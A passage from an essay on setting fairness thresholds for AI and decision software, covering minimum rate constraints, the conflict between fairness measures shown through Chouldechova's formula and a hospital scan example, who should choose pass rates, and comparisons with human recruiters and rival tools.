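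Mittelstadt and colleagues want developers to replace equality constraints with "minimum rate constraints", which set a minimum selection rate, precision or recall for every group. Developers can't meet these constraints by lowering any group's rate. In an experiment on the Adult census data, the researchers raised the rate of favourable predictions for women to match the rate for men, without reducing the men's rate. They built and judged the models on the same data, so the experiment shows that this can be done but not how well it would work on new cases.

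For a given gap, levelling up usually produces a less accurate system than an ordinary equality constraint does. In cancer screening, this means more scans for healthy people and higher spending. Levelling up also uses a separate cut-off for each group, which may be acceptable in medicine but is a legal problem in hiring. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests.

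A minimum rate can also be too permissive. System Z fails 18% of the tests about group A and 1% of those about group B. A sufficientarian who holds the negative thesis would not object if an 82% pass rate is enough. The philosopher Paula Casal takes a more moderate position. *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises it as the view that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but not replace them. A tester who takes this view would set a minimum for each group and still ask why one group fares so much worse.

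Counting the groups that meet the minimum would be a poor test of fairness. Suppose the minimum is 90%. One system passes 91% of tests for four groups and 40% for the fifth, while another passes 91% for three groups and 89% for two. The count favours the first system, although it badly fails one group. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) acknowledges that many philosophers reject this kind of count as a guide to policy. It defends a simpler division between outcomes that meet the standard and outcomes that don't, used to signal that someone should consider a remedy.

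Other proposals combine a limit on inequality with protection against loss. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) pairs equality with a baseline for each group, so that developers can't reach equality by pushing the better-off group below its baseline. *Yielding Fairness* (2026), which concerns systems that rank candidates, looks for changes that leave every group's level of objections the same or lower. In one example, the two groups start at one half and one quarter, and the rule excludes closing the gap by raising the lower level to one half. Imana and colleagues suggest a similar condition for Meta, that its system not reduce the total number of times users see an advertisement.

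A rule that no group may end up worse off works well for medical accuracy but badly for jobs. If men hold 80 of an employer's 100 posts because of past discrimination, women can't gain any unless men lose some, so the rule would preserve the 80-20 split. A fixed minimum doesn't have this problem, but someone has to justify its level.

### Why 80% and not 81%

Suppose the threshold is 80%, and two companies' systems pass 79% and 81% of their tests. The systems differ by two passes in every hundred tests, yet only the second company can sell its product.

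People accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds elsewhere in law because rules need exact limits. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour gives drivers and police a rule they can apply without guessing, even though 71 is hardly more dangerous than 69 and many nearby limits would work equally well. A regulator setting a pass rate therefore doesn't need a special reason to choose 80% over 81%, but does need one to choose 80% over 95%, because that choice determines how many people get biased answers.

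Speed limits also show how to make a somewhat arbitrary line less unfair. A driver under the limit can still be guilty of dangerous driving, for instance in thick fog. Likewise, a pass rate of 81% shouldn't protect a company from a well-founded complaint. Penalties for speeding often rise with speed, and a regulator could similarly ask for a plan of correction at 79% and ban the product at 50%.

The comparison with speed limits is weaker on measurement. Police can measure a car's speed fairly precisely, whereas a system with a true pass rate of 80% would score 79% or less on about 23% of 1,000-question tests. A company could therefore land on the wrong side of the line by bad luck, which matters more than the line being arbitrary.

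### Limits that conflict with each other

A regulator may not be able to avoid choosing a fairness measure by limiting the gap on several. As the dispute over COMPAS showed, an imperfect system may be unable to meet all the limits if the groups' underlying rates differ. In 2016, Alexandra Chouldechova proved one version of this result, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved another.

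Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which patients to send for a scan. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, and half of group A is ill, compared with a fifth of group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients sent for a scan (recall) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0 points |
| Scanned patients who are ill (precision) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0 points |
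| Healthy patients sent for a scan | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 15 points |

The software is equal on two measures and very unequal on the last. Chouldechova's formula explains why:

share of healthy patients scanned = [share ill ÷ (1 − share ill)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

If precision and recall are the same for both groups but the share of ill patients differs, the share of healthy patients scanned must differ too. The hospital could close that gap by scanning another 120 healthy patients from group B, but this would be levelling down. Only half of the scanned patients in group B would then be ill, so precision would be 30 points lower for group B than for the other group.

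Allowing small gaps doesn't help much at this level of accuracy. If recall and precision were each allowed to differ by 5 points in whichever direction helps most, the gap in needless scans would still be about 10 points. A more accurate system could meet all three limits. If 95% of the scanned patients in each group were ill and recall stayed at 80%, the gap in needless scans would be about 3 points.

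Until the system is that accurate, the regulator has to decide which errors matter most. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend starting from the harm. In cancer screening, a missed case is usually much worse than an unnecessary scan, so recall should come first. If the police use software to find wanted people in a crowd, the main danger is arresting an innocent person, so reducing wrongful matches should come first. The same error can also have different consequences in different uses. A missed match doesn't harm an innocent person in that crowd, but it could contribute to a migrant's deportation if the authorities use face recognition to check compliance with visa conditions.

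After choosing the harm, the regulator still has to choose how to count it. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast the share of prisoners who are innocent with the share of innocent people who are in prison. In the hospital example, 20% of the scanned patients in each group are healthy, which looks fair to someone reviewing the scans, but a healthy patient in group A is four times as likely to have a needless scan as one in group B.

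### Ways of choosing the number

LangBiTe's users set their own thresholds. Morales and colleagues deliberately prescribe no moral standard, because societies disagree about what counts as bias. That reasoning is sensible for a tool that anyone in the world can download, but it is a weaker argument for letting a company decide how much bias the public should accept. A strict threshold burdens the company, while the failures that a lenient one permits harm other people. A developer who has already tested the system can also choose a threshold it will pass.

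A regulator can hold every competitor to the same number and has a public mandate to balance conflicting interests. But one number may have to cover very different uses, and regulators are slow. The four-fifths ratio dates from 1972 and was still in the EEOC's Guidelines in 2026.

The people a system affects know best which failures hurt. A developer might regard a refusal as harmless, but people who can't get an answer about their own religion might disagree. Consulting the people affected also fits the relational view, since it is hard to relate as equals if one group sets the terms for another. However, a group's representatives may disagree with many of its members, and large groups can outvote small ones. Individuals would also keep the right to complain about a threshold their group had agreed to. It may work better to let affected groups identify the grave failures and veto exceptions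 than to have them negotiate a percentage.

Whoever decides still needs grounds for the number. One method is to work back from the expected harm:

highest acceptable failure rate = acceptable number of failures ÷ number of uses

If an agency handles 20,000 emergency calls a year and decides that bias may delay no more than five of them, the highest acceptable failure rate is 0.025%. The required pass rate is then 99.975%, far above the 95% in LangBiTe's example. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets that rate, the agency would need about 12,000 tests without a failure. By starting from a number of calls, the agency has to think about people instead of percentages, but it still has to judge whether five delayed calls are acceptable.

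A threshold is easier to defend when it comes from a comparison with people or other software. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 12% of qualified women and 8% of qualified men, while human recruiters reject 20% of the women and 12% of the men, and a rival tool at the same price rejects 7% and 6%.

| | Qualified women rejected | Qualified men rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
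| The tool | 12% | 8% | 4 points |
| Rival tool | 7% | 6% | 1 point |

The tool is clearly better than the recruiters for both sexes, and banning it could leave more women without jobs. But if human performance is the only standard, a gap of nearly 8 points would also be acceptable. Recruiters also make different mistakes, so a woman whom one wrongly rejects may succeed with the next, whereas a tool used by hundreds of employers may reject her every time.

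The tool is hard to justify against its rival, because an employer with 10,000 qualified female applicants would wrongly reject 500 more of them by choosing it. Disparate impact law applies a similar test, under which an employer can lose a case by ignoring an equally effective practice that causes less disparity. A standard based on the best alternative becomes stricter as technology improves, without anyone having to revise a fixed number. But companies may not look very hard for alternatives, and the best one available may still be bad. The standard therefore works best alongside a minimum for each group, with someone other than the seller choosing the systems to compare.

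The Meta settlement shows what such a comparison could add. Imana and colleagues generally reached more people than Meta's system did just by splitting each advertisement's budget between groups. They don't present this as a finished solution, partly because equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of views. But if the settlement had required Meta to match the best available alternative, the company would have had to explain why it couldn't do at least as well.
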